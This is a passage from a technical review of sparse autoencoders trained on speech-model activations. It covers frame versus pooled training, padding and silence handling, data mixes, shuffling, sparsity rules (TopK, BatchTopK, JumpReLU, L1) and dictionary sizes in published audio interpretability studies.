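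In an SAE with 200 features, 20 of them active at a time, one feature detected Spanish segments with 99.2% precision and 95.5% recall. Most of its few false positives were native Spanish speakers talking in English, so it probably responds to accent as well as language. In an SAE with 300 features, it split into one feature for Spanish-speaking men and another for Spanish-speaking women. The 200-feature SAE also had a feature that detected hold music, with 92.3% precision and 99.1% recall.

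Pluth and colleagues had less success interpreting features without labels. When they listened to segments that shared an active feature, they could rarely tell what the segments had in common, and it was unclear how the SAE represented continuous qualities such as pitch and speaking rate. *LISE* (2026) argues against large sparse dictionaries for speaker embeddings because such qualities are continuous, and proposes 5 to 50 components instead. This objection may well hold for pitch, but the Spanish feature shows that it doesn't apply to everything in an embedding.

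### Putting the reconstruction back

A pooled SAE's output cannot usefully replace a recogniser's activations. Whisper's decoder takes 1,500 vectors, and the SAE produces one. Copying that vector to every frame would supply the right number but remove the order of the sounds. Whisper adds position information only at the encoder's input, so identical frames stay identical through all later encoder layers, and the decoder would receive the same vector at every position.

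The closest experiment comes from robotics. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares two kinds of SAE with the same settings in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. One kind reconstructs each token's vector, while the other reconstructs the mean over all tokens and uses the result at every position. When these reconstructions replaced the activations in the part of the model that produces actions, the robot's success rate averaged 83.6% with the token-level SAEs and 8.9% with the pooled ones, compared with 93.8% for the unmodified model.

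Pooling did less damage at layers 14 to 17 of the part of the model that handles images and text, where the robot still succeeded 60–85% of the time with the copied mean. At layers 0 to 12 of that part, it never succeeded. Copying a mean may be tolerable once the later computation no longer depends on differences between positions, but transcription depends on them to the end.

A pooled SAE's reconstruction can be substituted into the model if the model itself pools. In *From Black Box to Biomarker*, Plantinga, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a Parkinson's disease detector on Whisper small. A trained layer computes a weighted average of the frames, and a classifier predicts from that average. They trained an SAE with 64 features on the weighted average. When they gave the classifier the SAE's reconstruction instead, its F1 fell by less than two percentage points. The test set had only 32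 people, so a difference that small is hard to measure.

A weighted average can also preserve short events. If the five cough frames received half the total weight, the cough would contribute 2 to the average instead of 0.04. In the Parkinson's detector, the weights tended to be higher in quiet stretches, such as pauses and weak or breathy speech. These weights show which parts of a recording the detector uses, but not when each SAE feature is active.

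The codec researchers switched to training on single frames when they needed to produce sound. In a September 2026 follow-up with the same main title, Wang, Feng and colleagues altered the frames and decoded them into audio. For each pair of groups, such as North American and British speakers, they selected the 30 features most associated with each group. Wherever a selected feature was active, they set it to a negative value if it belonged to the original group and to a positive value if it belonged to the target group. They then used separate classifiers to evaluate the rebuilt speech.

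Changing female voices to male ones worked in all five codecs. The reverse worked strongly in three and more weakly in DAC and EnCodec. Changing North American accents to British ones moved the classifier's estimate in the intended direction in every codec, but changing them to South Asian accents had a weaker and less consistent effect. In Mimi, 30 randomly chosen features produced smaller shifts than the selected ones. Steering generally raised the word error rate and lowered the predicted sound quality.

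Two details weaken the accent result. At a strength of zero, the procedure switches off both groups' features, whichever way the researchers intend to shift the accent. In three codecs, the classifier already scored British speakers as much more North American at that setting, so part of the shift may come from damaged speech. The selection score also counts how often a feature fires in each recording without dividing by the recording's length. If one group's recordings are longer, features common to all speech can look specific to that group.

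### Slow traits in a frame SAE

An accent lasts for the whole recording, but a frame SAE has to represent it separately on each frame. Aparin and colleagues had to remove about 2,000 of their SAEs' 6,144 features before a classifier could no longer recognise accents. A smaller set carried most of the useful information, but for accents and emotions that set still contained roughly 500 to 3,000 features.

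Ten to 150 features were enough for speaker gender and background noise. Both usually last as long as an accent does, so duration alone can't explain why accent is spread across so many features. Aparin and colleagues point to the number of cues, since accent affects individual speech sounds as well as rhythm and intonation. A frame SAE with separate features for different vowels could easily encode some accent information in each of them.

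These counts also depend on the classifier. Erasing the letter "A" took 1,152 features when the classifier had no penalty on its weights. With a standard penalty, erasing a vowel took only 160 to 400. Aparin and colleagues prefer the higher figure because a penalty can hide information that is still there, but they report that the classifier with no penalty was numerically unstable.

Other frame-level results are mixed. The LessWrong post *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders* reports that an SAE three times as wide as the activations did not separate speakers by gender, though a few features differed between accents. The accent dataset was too small to train a classifier. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) finds that a small group of features in a speech generator responds strongly to each emotion, and it steers with only six features.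 Its comparison held the text and speaker constant, which is harder to do with real recordings.

No published study appears to compare frame and pooled training on the same speech encoder and the same recordings, so it is unknown whether pooling would concentrate accent information in fewer features. Testing this would take fairly little compute, because one pass through the encoder provides both the frames and their averages. A fair comparison would require tuning k separately for each design and counting how many features an accent classifier needs.

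### Pooling feature values afterwards

For work on a recogniser, frame training is the safer default. Anyone can pool the feature values later, but a pooled SAE can't show when something happened. The choice of pooling rule still matters, as three invented features in a 500-frame recording show:

| Feature | Maximum | Mean | Mean over non-zero values | Share of frames active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
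| Cough: 4 on 5 frames | 4 | 0.04 | 4 | 1% |
| Breathy voice: 0.5 on all frames | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Hum: 4 on 1 frame, 0.2 on 99 frames | 4 | 0.048 | 0.24 | 20% |

The maximum can't distinguish the cough from a hum with one spike. The mean over non-zero values can, but it would also be 4 for a feature that stayed at 4 through the whole recording. Only the plain mean decodes directly to the average reconstruction. The maxima of different features may come from different frames, so decoding them together can give a vector that doesn't resemble any moment in the recording.

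For recording-level analysis, Aparin and colleagues used each feature's maximum activation across frames, so their recording-level firing rates depend on recording length. A feature that fired independently on 1% of frames would appear in 63% of two-second recordings and 99% of ten-second ones. Real firings come in runs, which weakens the effect, but it is still worth cutting recordings to equal lengths before comparing them.

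The classifiers in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* used the mean over non-zero values for SAE features and the plain mean for raw activations. This difference in pooling may partly explain the small differences in AUC between the two inputs.

One study, *AR&D* (Faisal, Ta and colleagues, 2026), compared pooling rules directly, though on the language-model layers of Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about sound. It ranked clips for each feature, captioned the top four, and used a language model to name the feature from the captions. It then compared the names with the labels of a sound-event dataset. Ranking by mean activation gave an F1 of 0.42, ranking by the share of active tokens gave 0.45, and ranking by the product of the two gave 0.60. The product favours clips in which a feature is both strong and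 sustained, so it suits choosing examples to listen to but would be a poor way to find a brief sound such as a single cough.

### Using neighbouring frames together

An SAE could also train on spans of a few frames. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) does this for text. It encodes the mean activation of a span and trains the SAE to reconstruct that mean, predict the neighbouring span's mean, or do both. With spans of 10 speech frames, or 200 milliseconds, ten hours of audio would give 180,000 examples. A cough that filled half a span would have a mean of 2, so it would be much more likely to stay in the top k. But a short vowel would share its span with the sounds around it.

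Other designs keep one set of feature values per token but link them across time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one part of the dictionary to give similar values on adjacent tokens and leaves the rest free to change. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learns a persistence coefficient for each feature, which ranks features from fast to slow without labels. Both were developed for language models. The idea seems well suited to speech, where a consonant may last a few frames and a speaker's voice lasts the whole recording, but no version for a speech encoder appears to have been published.

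A standard SAE selects the top k features separately for each frame, so a tiny change in the input can replace one feature with another. These designs address that problem, which also occurs in video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the correlation between a feature's values on consecutive frames, which was 0.435 for the original activations and 0.277 for the SAE features. Adding a training term that encouraged consistency over time raised the SAE correlation to 0.299, recovering about a seventh of the drop. The same correlation is easy to compute for a speech SAE, and computing it within steady vowels would help separate this switching from real changes in the sound.

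## Collecting the frames: padding, silence, data mix and shuffling

A frame-level SAE trains on whatever frames the collection script saves, and many of them may contain no recorded sound. A 14.53-second clip fills about 727 of Whisper's 1,500 frames, and the other 773 are padding. If the script saves every frame, padding makes up 52% of the vectors from that clip and 90% of those from a three-second clip.

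### How Whisper treats padding

Whisper's standard code pads short waveforms with zeros but does not pass the recording's length to the encoder. Mintlify's documentation of the code shows the encoder passing only the frames to each transformer layer, without a mask (a list of positions for attention to ignore). The attention function that Sadov quotes can apply a mask, but only if the caller supplies one. Speech and padding frames can therefore attend to each other.

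The decoder also attends to the padding. *NPUsper* (2026) describes a version of Whisper for phone chips that pads to shorter fixed lengths and masks the padding when the decoder attends to the encoder's output. Without that mask, the decoder's highest-scoring tokens for one test sentence began to differ after step 10. This suggests that padding can affect a transcript, but a single sentence on a modified system can't establish how often it does.

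Leaving the padding out of the input can make Whisper's transcription much worse. In *Moonshine*, Jeffries, King and colleagues (2024) ran Whisper tiny.en on clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. With normal padding, the word error rate was 5.21%. Without it, the rate was 107.38% when the frames received the position codes from the start of the 30-second window, and 18.45% when they received those from the end. Some modified encoders accept short inputs, such as the Hugging Face file *whisper model modified*, which cuts the position codes to fit. An SAE that uses one of these encoders would be trained on activations from a model that may no longer transcribe properly.

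Whisper's design implies that the padding frames of a clip differ almost only in position before the first transformer layer. Digital silence gives identical spectrogram columns, which the convolutions turn into identical vectors, apart from a frame or so at each edge. Whisper then adds a different position code to each frame. In the transformer layers, attention can add information from the speech to the padding frames. The SAE studies of Whisper described so far don't report how similar the padding vectors remain, how large they are or how much information about the speaker they contain.

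Activations on padding frames could be unusually large. Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization*, found extreme activation values in Whisper similar to those known from language models. In one decoder layer, an attention head put most of its weight on a special token that contributed almost nothing to the result. They adopt the explanation that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add has to put its weight where it has little effect. Padding frames could serve this purpose well in the encoder, but this is a guess, because Wagner and colleagues examined attention only in the decoder.

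The loss is a squared error, so at the same relative error, an activation vector three times as long adds nine times as much to the loss. Aparin and colleagues normalised their input activations to unit norm, which removes this imbalance if each vector is normalised separately.

A few dozen clips are enough to check a particular layer by comparing the norms of padding and speech frames, measuring how similar padding frames are across clips at the same position, and training a probe to identify the speaker from padding frames alone. If the probe does better than chance on new recordings of the same speakers, information from the speech has leaked into the padding.

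### Padding changes HuBERT-style encoders differently

HuBERT accepts recordings of any length, so it needs padding only when a batch contains recordings of different lengths. This padding can change the vectors for the real audio. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured this effect in WavLM Base, whose first convolution layer normalises each channel by its mean and variance over the whole input, including the padded zeros. If a channel averages zero over the recording and padding doubles the input's length, the variance halves and every normalised value in the real audio grows by a factor of √2.

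Elabid and Arar padded 500 randomly chosen files to four seconds and compared the frames of real audio with those from unpadded files. At layer 4, padding changed the frames by an average of 31% of the features' average size. Trimming silence from the ends of the files raised this to 44%, because shorter files need more padding. A mask reduced these figures to 15% and 34% but could not remove the effect, because masks act only in the transformer layers, after the normalisation.

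Padding did not consistently harm the deepfake detectors that Elabid and Arar trained on these features. They avoid it because a recording's vectors should not depend on which other files share its batch. HuBERT base has the same kind of normalisation, so the same precaution makes sense there. The simplest method is to process one recording at a time, as Aparin and colleagues do in their example code for HuBERT. Batching recordings of exactly equal length also works.

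### Which padding frames to keep

Whisper's encoder has to process the padding, but the script doesn't have to save every frame. The table shows four ways to choose which frames to save from clips of 14.53 seconds.

| Treatment | Frames saved per window | Share that is padding |
|---|---|---|
| Save everything | 1,500 | 52% |
| Drop padding with a length mask | 727 | 0% |
| Drop padding but keep a random 5% of it | 766 | 5% |
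| Join two clips and save everything | 1,500 | 3% |

Saving every frame, including padding, makes the loss hard to interpret. Suppose the average error is 0.30 on speech frames and 0.05 on padding, which is plausible if padding is repetitive. The overall average is then 0.17, even though the SAE reconstructs speech no better. Adding shorter clips, which contain more padding, would lower the average further. The dictionary also uses some of its features for padding, perhaps to represent different positions in the window, and under BatchTopK padding changes how many active features are left for speech.

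A length mask avoids all this. The script divides the number of samples in the original recording by 320, rounds up and saves that many frames. Attention has still mixed information from the padding into the saved frames, which is correct because the recogniser uses them in that form. The drawback is in substitution tests, where the decoder reads all 1,500 frames. Either the SAE has to reconstruct padding frames that were not in its training data, or the tester keeps the original vectors for those frames and reports it.

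Keeping a small random sample of padding is a reasonable compromise for an SAE that will later replace every frame. The sample should come from the whole padded stretch, because the position codes differ along it. Five percent is only a starting point, because no published study seems to have compared different percentages.

Joining clips uses the encoder more efficiently, because it does the same amount of computation for a full window as for a nearly empty one. It also puts speech in the later part of the window. An SAE trained on short clips gets speech frames only from early positions, even if the script drops all the padding. *Connecting Speech Encoder and Large Language Model for ASR* (2023) describes a related failure in a module that passed Whisper's frames to a language model. After training on padded clips, the module ignored the end of the window and left words out of long recordings.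 Joining randomly chosen clips, up to a random total length of at most 30 seconds, considerably reduced the omissions.

Joining segments at random is a problem for an SAE because attention then mixes unrelated speakers and rooms, and the dictionary may learn features for the joins themselves. Joining neighbouring segments of the same recording avoids most of this. Jeffries and colleagues did so when preparing training data for their own recogniser, combining successive segments no more than two seconds apart into clips of 4 to 30 seconds. Long recordings can instead be cut into consecutive 30-second windows.

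It is unclear whether Aparin and colleagues trained on padded clips, because their paper doesn't mention padding and their repository leaves out the training code. For a test of feature stability, they list 749,450 frames from 500 LibriSpeech clips, or about 1,499 per clip, which is almost exactly 30 seconds. Natural clip lengths can't easily explain that average, since Jeffries and colleagues found only nine clips longer than 30 seconds among the 2,620 in one LibriSpeech test set. The team probably padded the clips.

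The other figures in the same test are inconsistent with padding every clip to 30 seconds. The team lists 74,700 frames for 500 clips of environmental sound and 86,220 for 500 pieces of music, or 149 and 172 frames per clip. The LibriSpeech figure may also contain an extra digit, since 74,945 frames would be 150 per clip, similar to the other two. If the released Whisper SAEs have a much higher error on padding frames than on speech, that would be indirect evidence that training included little or no padding.

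### Silence inside recordings

Recorded silence, unlike padding, contains room noise, breathing and microphone hum, and its place in a sentence is meaningful. Sadov's SAEs for Whisper large-v3 and large-v1 include features for the start of speech after a silence, for silence before a sound and for the pause after a repeated sound. Aparin and colleagues found one feature for the beginning of speech and one for the end in layer 11 of HuBERT. They averaged one-second spectrogram excerpts centred on the frames where a feature fired and looked for sound concentrated just after the centre (a beginning) or just before it (an end). They found similar features in other layers and in Whisper. Cutting all silence from the training data would remove much of what these features respond to.

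Too much silence causes problems, especially when the amount differs between groups of recordings. In the deepfake dataset that Elabid and Arar used, genuine recordings begin with a median of 0.77 seconds of silence and fake ones with 0.05 seconds. A classifier given only the durations of silence at the start and end of each recording had an error rate of about 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. An SAE feature for silence would separate genuine from fake recordings in this dataset without representing anything about the voice.

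Silence can also affect the choice of layer. When Elabid and Arar trimmed the ends of the recordings, the ranking of WavLM's layers changed, especially for layers 1 and 2. On the main test set, layer 5 was still the best after mild trimming, but layer 6 was the best after the strictest trimming. Probes used to choose a layer should therefore treat silence the same way as the SAE's training data.

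The usual tool for removing silence is a voice activity detector, which marks stretches of speech by their energy or with a trained classifier. Energy thresholds are easy to set badly. Elabid and Arar's main setting removed only leading and trailing sound more than 40 decibels below the loudest part of the file, and they warn that cutting at 20 or 15 decibels may also remove quiet speech. A detector that works inside sentences can do more damage, because it may cut quiet consonants such as "f" or the brief, nearly silent closure in a "p". Detectors may also remove laughs, coughs and breaths.

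Some projects need the frames that a speech detector discards. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* reports that Whisper small transcribes nonexistent speech in 73% of the non-speech test clips. An SAE trained only on detected speech would be poorly suited to studying these hallucinations.

If filtering is necessary, it is better to encode the unedited recording and then use the detector's timestamps to select frames. Cutting silence out of the waveform before encoding changes the position and surroundings of every later sound, and attention carries the change into the activations.

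Down-weighting keeps silence in the data but limits its influence. Give each frame a weight $w_t$ and minimise

$$L = \frac{\sum_t w_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

If 40% of a recording is silence, a weight of 0.25 for silent frames reduces their share of the total weight to 14%. Saving only a random quarter of the silent frames has nearly the same effect and takes less compute, since the SAE processes fewer vectors. Under BatchTopK, however, down-weighted frames can still use active features that would otherwise go to other frames in the batch.

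For general use, I would be inclined to neither filter nor reweight short pauses.

Pauses of up to about a second are part of the rhythm of speech, but keeping only a random sample of the frames from longer silences stops silence from dominating the training data. That cut-off is a judgement, since the published SAE work on speech doesn't compare ways of handling silence.

### The data mix

The recordings determine which features are worth learning. Aparin and colleagues drew from 14 datasets and report that an average batch was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Their script picked a dataset with probability proportional to its number of clips times a chosen weight, then picked a clip from it at random. If each clip supplies frames in proportion to its length, a dataset's share of the training frames is proportional to its weight times its hours. On that assumption, the roughly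 2,780 hours break down as follows.

| Source | Hours available | Weight | Share of training | Hours drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriHeavy (audiobooks) | 50,000 | 0.1 | 31% | 852 |
| LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 960 | 1 | 6% | 164 |
| Four expressive or emotional speech sets | 69 | 3–6 | 2% | 56 |
| MTG-Jamendo (music) | 3,777 | 2 | 46% | 1,287 |
| Seven sets of noise and other sounds | 977 | 1–5 | 15% | 420 |

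The totals come to 39% speech, 46% music and 15% sounds, close to the reported mix. A high weight does little for a small dataset. The emotional speech set ESD has the highest weight, 6, but only 11 hours of audio, so training goes through it about once. Around 95% of the speech comes from the two audiobook collections, so someone studying telephone calls or spontaneous conversation would have good reason to train on a different mix. The hallucination paper suggests that a lack of Chinese speech in training explains why inserting these SAEs raises the character error rate on Chinese.

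The breakdown depends on how the script handled clip length. If it padded every short clip to 30 seconds and saved all the frames, datasets of short clips would take a larger share. If it used only the first 30 seconds of each song, music would take a smaller share. The reported 2,800 hours is a count of frames converted to time, so it would include any padding. A collection script should log the number of frames saved from each dataset, separately for speech, silence and padding.

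Before encoding the recordings, Aparin and colleagues also added noise with a probability of 5% and music with a probability of 2.5%. The signal-to-noise ratio ranged from 0 decibels (equal power) to 20 decibels (the recording has 100 times the power of the added sound). The added sound exposes the dictionary to noisy speech, but the paper doesn't compare SAEs trained with and without it, so its benefit is unknown.

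### Storage and the streaming buffer

Each training step used 2,500 activation vectors, or 50 seconds of audio at 50 frames a second. Over 200,000 steps, that gives

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}500 = 500{,}000{,}000 \text{ vectors},$$

which is 10 million seconds, or 2,778 hours.

All of these vectors for one layer of Whisper small contain 384 billion numbers. They take up 1.54 terabytes at four bytes each, or 0.77 terabytes at two bytes each. All 12 layers take up 18.4 or 9.2 terabytes. The audio itself, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, takes up only 0.32 terabytes, so keeping the audio and computing activations during SAE training requires less storage.

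Aparin and colleagues used a buffer of 100 batches, or 250,000 vectors. It covers 83 minutes of audio and takes up 0.77 gigabytes per layer at four bytes per number. The encoder fills the buffer, and the trainer draws random batches of vectors it has not yet used.

With streaming, a later experiment has to run the encoder again. Training several SAEs from the same stream avoids some of these repeat runs, provided their settings are known in advance. For a smaller project, saving the activations may be simpler. 100 hours of audio gives 18 million vectors, or about 28 gigabytes per layer at two bytes per number. Saving one randomly chosen frame in five from 500 hours takes the same space and covers more speakers and recordings. This is often better, because the frames left out closely resemble their neighbours.

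### Why the order of frames matters

Without shuffling, a batch of 2,500 frames might be 50 seconds of one person in one room. The SAE would adjust to that voice, then to the next, and each update would rest on much less evidence than the batch size suggests. A standard approximation for the number of independent examples in a sequence is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours and the correlation fades geometrically with distance. If $\rho$ is 0.9, 2,500 consecutive frames are worth about 132 independent ones when estimating an average. The true figure for speech may be lower still, because a speaker's voice and the room's acoustics hardly fade over 50 seconds.

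Suppose the buffer holds 500 recordings of ten seconds each. A random batch contains about five frames from each recording, and the chance that a frame's immediate neighbour is in the same batch is about 1%. Each update therefore reflects many voices and sounds. The near copies are still in the data, but they usually fall in different batches.

A buffer shuffles only the frames it holds. If a script read all the speech before the music, an 83-minute buffer would barely mix them, so the script also needs to read the recordings in random order. Long files also need a limit, because a four-minute song gives 12,000 frames, nearly 5% of the buffer, and would supply about 120 frames to each batch.

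If a script shuffles all frames before setting some aside for testing, many test frames will have a near copy in the training set, and the test error will look too low. The script should instead split the data by recording, or by speaker where labels exist, before shuffling. It should also save the recording name and frame number with each vector, so that anyone who finds an interesting feature can listen to the sound that activated it.

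## Choosing the sparsity rule, the dictionary width and the number of active features

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing the rule that sets weak features to zero, the number of features in the dictionary, and the number that may be active at once. Published work on speech gives only modest guidance on these choices. Aparin and colleagues compared several settings on Whisper and HuBERT, but most other groups used a single configuration or worked on a different kind of model.

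### Four sparsity rules

Write $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$ for the values that the SAE computes before it sets any of them to zero. The oldest rule keeps every positive value, $f = \text{ReLU}(z)$, and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 and true strength $a$ explains the whole vector. Training then minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 3 becomes 2.8, and a strength of 0.2 becomes zero.

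Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, cite this shrinkage as a reason for the newer rules. They also point out that an SAE can halve the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving all its feature values and doubling its decoder weights. Holding every decoder direction at length 1 prevents this.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each frame and needs no sparsity penalty, so it doesn't shrink the values it keeps. It uses the same number of features for a frame of silence as for a frame in the middle of a consonant.

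BatchTopK pools the allowance. In a batch of $n$ frames, it keeps the $nk$ largest values wherever they occur:

$$f_{t,j} = \begin{cases} z_{t,j} & \text{if } z_{t,j} \text{ is among the } nk \text{ largest values in the batch,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_j$:

$$f_j = z_j\,H(z_j - \theta_j),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged. The loss includes a penalty on the number of active features. A step function is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so training uses an artificial slope in a narrow band around each threshold.

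JumpReLU's drawback is that users cannot set the number of active features in advance. To get roughly 64, 32 and 16 active features on the language model GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues used penalty weights of 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.004. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, they used 0.001, 0.005 and 0.02. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) notes that an earlier evaluation of JumpReLU took the nearest match from its sweep and so compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity.

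A small example shows how the rules differ. A speech frame has the values 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.2, and a pause frame has 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Rule | Kept on the speech frame | Kept on the pause |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as used with L1 | all five | 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0 | 0.9, 0.4 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 | none |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.8 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 | 0.9 |

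The ReLU row looks dense because the L1 penalty acts during training, by pushing the weights towards values that make most of $z$ negative.

### Evidence on speech

Aparin and colleagues tried JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK and found BatchTopK slightly better on reconstruction and sparsity. They call this a preliminary analysis and give no figures, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Any padding in their training batches would have favoured BatchTopK, because TopK uses the same number of active features on every frame, even those that need only a few.

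Sadov compared L1 with TopK on Whisper and found that L1 tended to give lower reconstruction error, but TopK trained more reliably. In an experiment on background sound, using the middle block of Whisper large-v1, the L1 runs always ended in invalid numbers, while the TopK runs converged. Sadov doesn't report how many features were active in each SAE, so the L1 SAEs may have had lower error simply because more of their features were active. A change such as a lower learning rate might also have prevented the failures in the L1 runs.

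The evidence for BatchTopK is stronger in language models. With 32 active features, Bussmann and colleagues found lower reconstruction error for BatchTopK than for TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried. However, when they put the reconstructions back into Gemma, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, 16 active features. This is a reason not to rule out JumpReLU on reconstruction error alone when transcripts matter.

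L1 has one advantage unrelated to reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a single direction accounts for most of the variation between activation vectors. TopK can reconstruct the component along that direction in many equally good ways. If the component is 10, one aligned feature with the value 10 reproduces it exactly. So do two features that lie 60 degrees from the direction on opposite sides, each with the value 10, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favour either solution as long as both fit within $k$, but L1 favours the first because it penalises the sum of the feature values, which is 10 for the first and 20 for the second.

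As a result, different training runs produced different features for the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found this with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but not with ReLU and L1. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK on GPT-2 largely fixed the problem. Among the 50 features whose removal degraded the model most, the share that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error changed by less than 1%.

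It is not yet known whether Whisper's encoder has such a direction. Wagner and colleagues found extreme activation values in Whisper, but that doesn't establish that one direction dominates the frames an SAE trains on. A principal component analysis of a few hundred thousand frames would show whether one does in a given layer. In Delisle and Tan's models, the problem was worst where the first component accounted for more than 93% of the variance, and it was absent in the two models where that component accounted for 70% and 78%.

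BatchTopK is the sensible first choice for speech, mainly because the user can set the average number of active features directly. There is little evidence that it reconstructs speech activations better than the alternatives.

### The BatchTopK budget on unequal frames

When the feature directions barely overlap, dropping a feature with value $f$ adds about $f^2$ to the squared error. The largest values in the whole batch are therefore the ones to keep, because they reduce the total error most. On text, Bussmann and colleagues found that one BatchTopK SAE used from one feature to more than 80 on a single token. It used the fewest on the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information.

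Padding could play the same role in Whisper. Take a batch of 2,500 frames with $k = 50$, which gives a budget of 125,000 active features. If half the frames are padding and use 10 features each, they take 12,500. The remaining 112,500 go to 1,250 speech frames, or 90 each. In general, if a share $p$ of the frames is padding and each padding frame uses $a$ features, a speech frame gets on average

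$$L0_{\text{speech}} = \frac{k - p\,a}{1 - p}.$$

The average number of active features per speech frame is 54 at 10% padding and 410 at 90%, the share in a three-second clip. These SAEs would all have a reported L0 of 50, so a reader would assume they are equally sparse on speech.

Even without padding, the number of active features per frame varies with the type of sound. Aparin and colleagues' data mix is 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. With an average of 50 active features a frame, speech would get about 39 if music used 60 and the other sounds 50. These counts are hypothetical, but the real ones are easy to measure, and an SAE's documentation should report L0 separately for speech, music, silence and padding.

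### Active features at inference

During training, the features on a frame depend partly on which other frames share its batch. At inference, the same frame should always give the same features, so Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest value kept in each of many training batches and average these into one threshold $\theta$. The SAE then keeps every value above $\theta$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the same switch to a fixed threshold. With this threshold, the number of active features varies from frame to frame, and its average will drift from $k$ if the new audio is unlike the training data.

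In their test of feature stability, Aparin and colleagues kept the $50n$ largest values in each recording of $n$ frames. Each recording therefore averages exactly 50 active features per frame, but which features are active in a frame depends on the rest of the recording. Adding a loud burst of music to the end could switch off weak features in the speech at the start. If the script padded the clips, the speech frames probably had well over 50 active features each.

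*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, a later paper from the same group, uses the released SAEs and states that exactly 50 features are active on every frame. BatchTopK does not enforce this. The statement would be true if the group had applied ordinary TopK at inference, but the paper reports using the released BatchTopK implementation, so "about 50 on average" is the safer description.

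| Rule at inference | Active features on one frame | Depends on other frames? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | varies | no |
| Largest 50n values in a recording | varies, averaging 50 | yes |
| Largest 50 values on each frame | 50 | no |

The fixed threshold is the best default for new work. Using TopK on an SAE trained with BatchTopK also gives repeatable features, but it leaves complex frames with too few features and fills simple ones with weak features that the SAE would have dropped in training. The threshold should be estimated on batches that handle padding and silence the same way as the training data, and saved with the weights.

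### The AudioSAE sweep

Aparin and colleagues tested expansion factors of 8 and 32 and $k$ values of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200 across all layers. If they trained every combination, they trained 10 SAEs per layer, or 120 for a 12-layer encoder.

Raising $k$ lowered the reconstruction error. Width made little difference. For Whisper small, dictionaries with 6,144 features (8 times the vector length) and 24,576 features (32 times) gave similar error at the same sparsity. On HuBERT with few active features, the narrower dictionary did slightly better.

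They settled on an expansion factor of 8 and $k = 50$ as a compromise between error, sparsity, memory and the number of features that never fire. The released SAEs for Whisper large-v3 use the same expansion factor, which gives 10,240 features for the model's 1,280-dimensional vectors.

A shortage of data doesn't obviously explain the weak effect of width. With 50 active features on each of 500 million vectors, there are 25 billion activations, an average of about 4 million per feature in a dictionary of 6,144. With 24,576 features the average is still about 1 million, although rare features would get far fewer. The training settings could partly explain the weak effect, since the recipe gives a single learning rate and number of steps, and a wider SAE may need different ones.

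The comparison is also limited to error and feature survival. Aparin and colleagues ran their later experiments, on phonemes, accents and vocal sounds, only at the narrower width. A wider dictionary with the same error could still contain a cleaner feature for laughter, for example, or split laughter into several features that are each harder to find.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* reports such splitting in a speech generator. An SAE with 10,240 features had lower error than one with 4,096, but its emotion features were more fragmented, so the researchers kept the smaller one. They do not report a measurement of the fragmentation. The Spanish feature that Pluth and colleagues found in voice embeddings split similarly when the dictionary grew.

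### Other published settings

The settings in other audio work vary widely, partly because the inputs do.

| Study | Input | Vector length | Features | Expansion factor | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small and HuBERT base, frames | 768 | 6,144 | 8 | 50 on average |
| Hallucination paper | Whisper large-v3, frames | 1,280 | 10,240 | 8 | 50 on average |
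| Mariotte and colleagues | four audio encoders, averages | 768 | 2,048 | 2.7 | 20 to 512 |
| Wang and colleagues, March 2026 | audio codecs, averages | 128 to 1,024 | 256 to 20,480 | 2 to 20 | 7 to 512 |
| Wang and colleagues, September 2026 | audio codecs, frames | 128 to 1,024 | 1,280 to 10,240 | 10 | 13 to 103 |
| Sadov | Whisper tiny, frames | 384 | 200 | 0.5 | set by L1 penalty |
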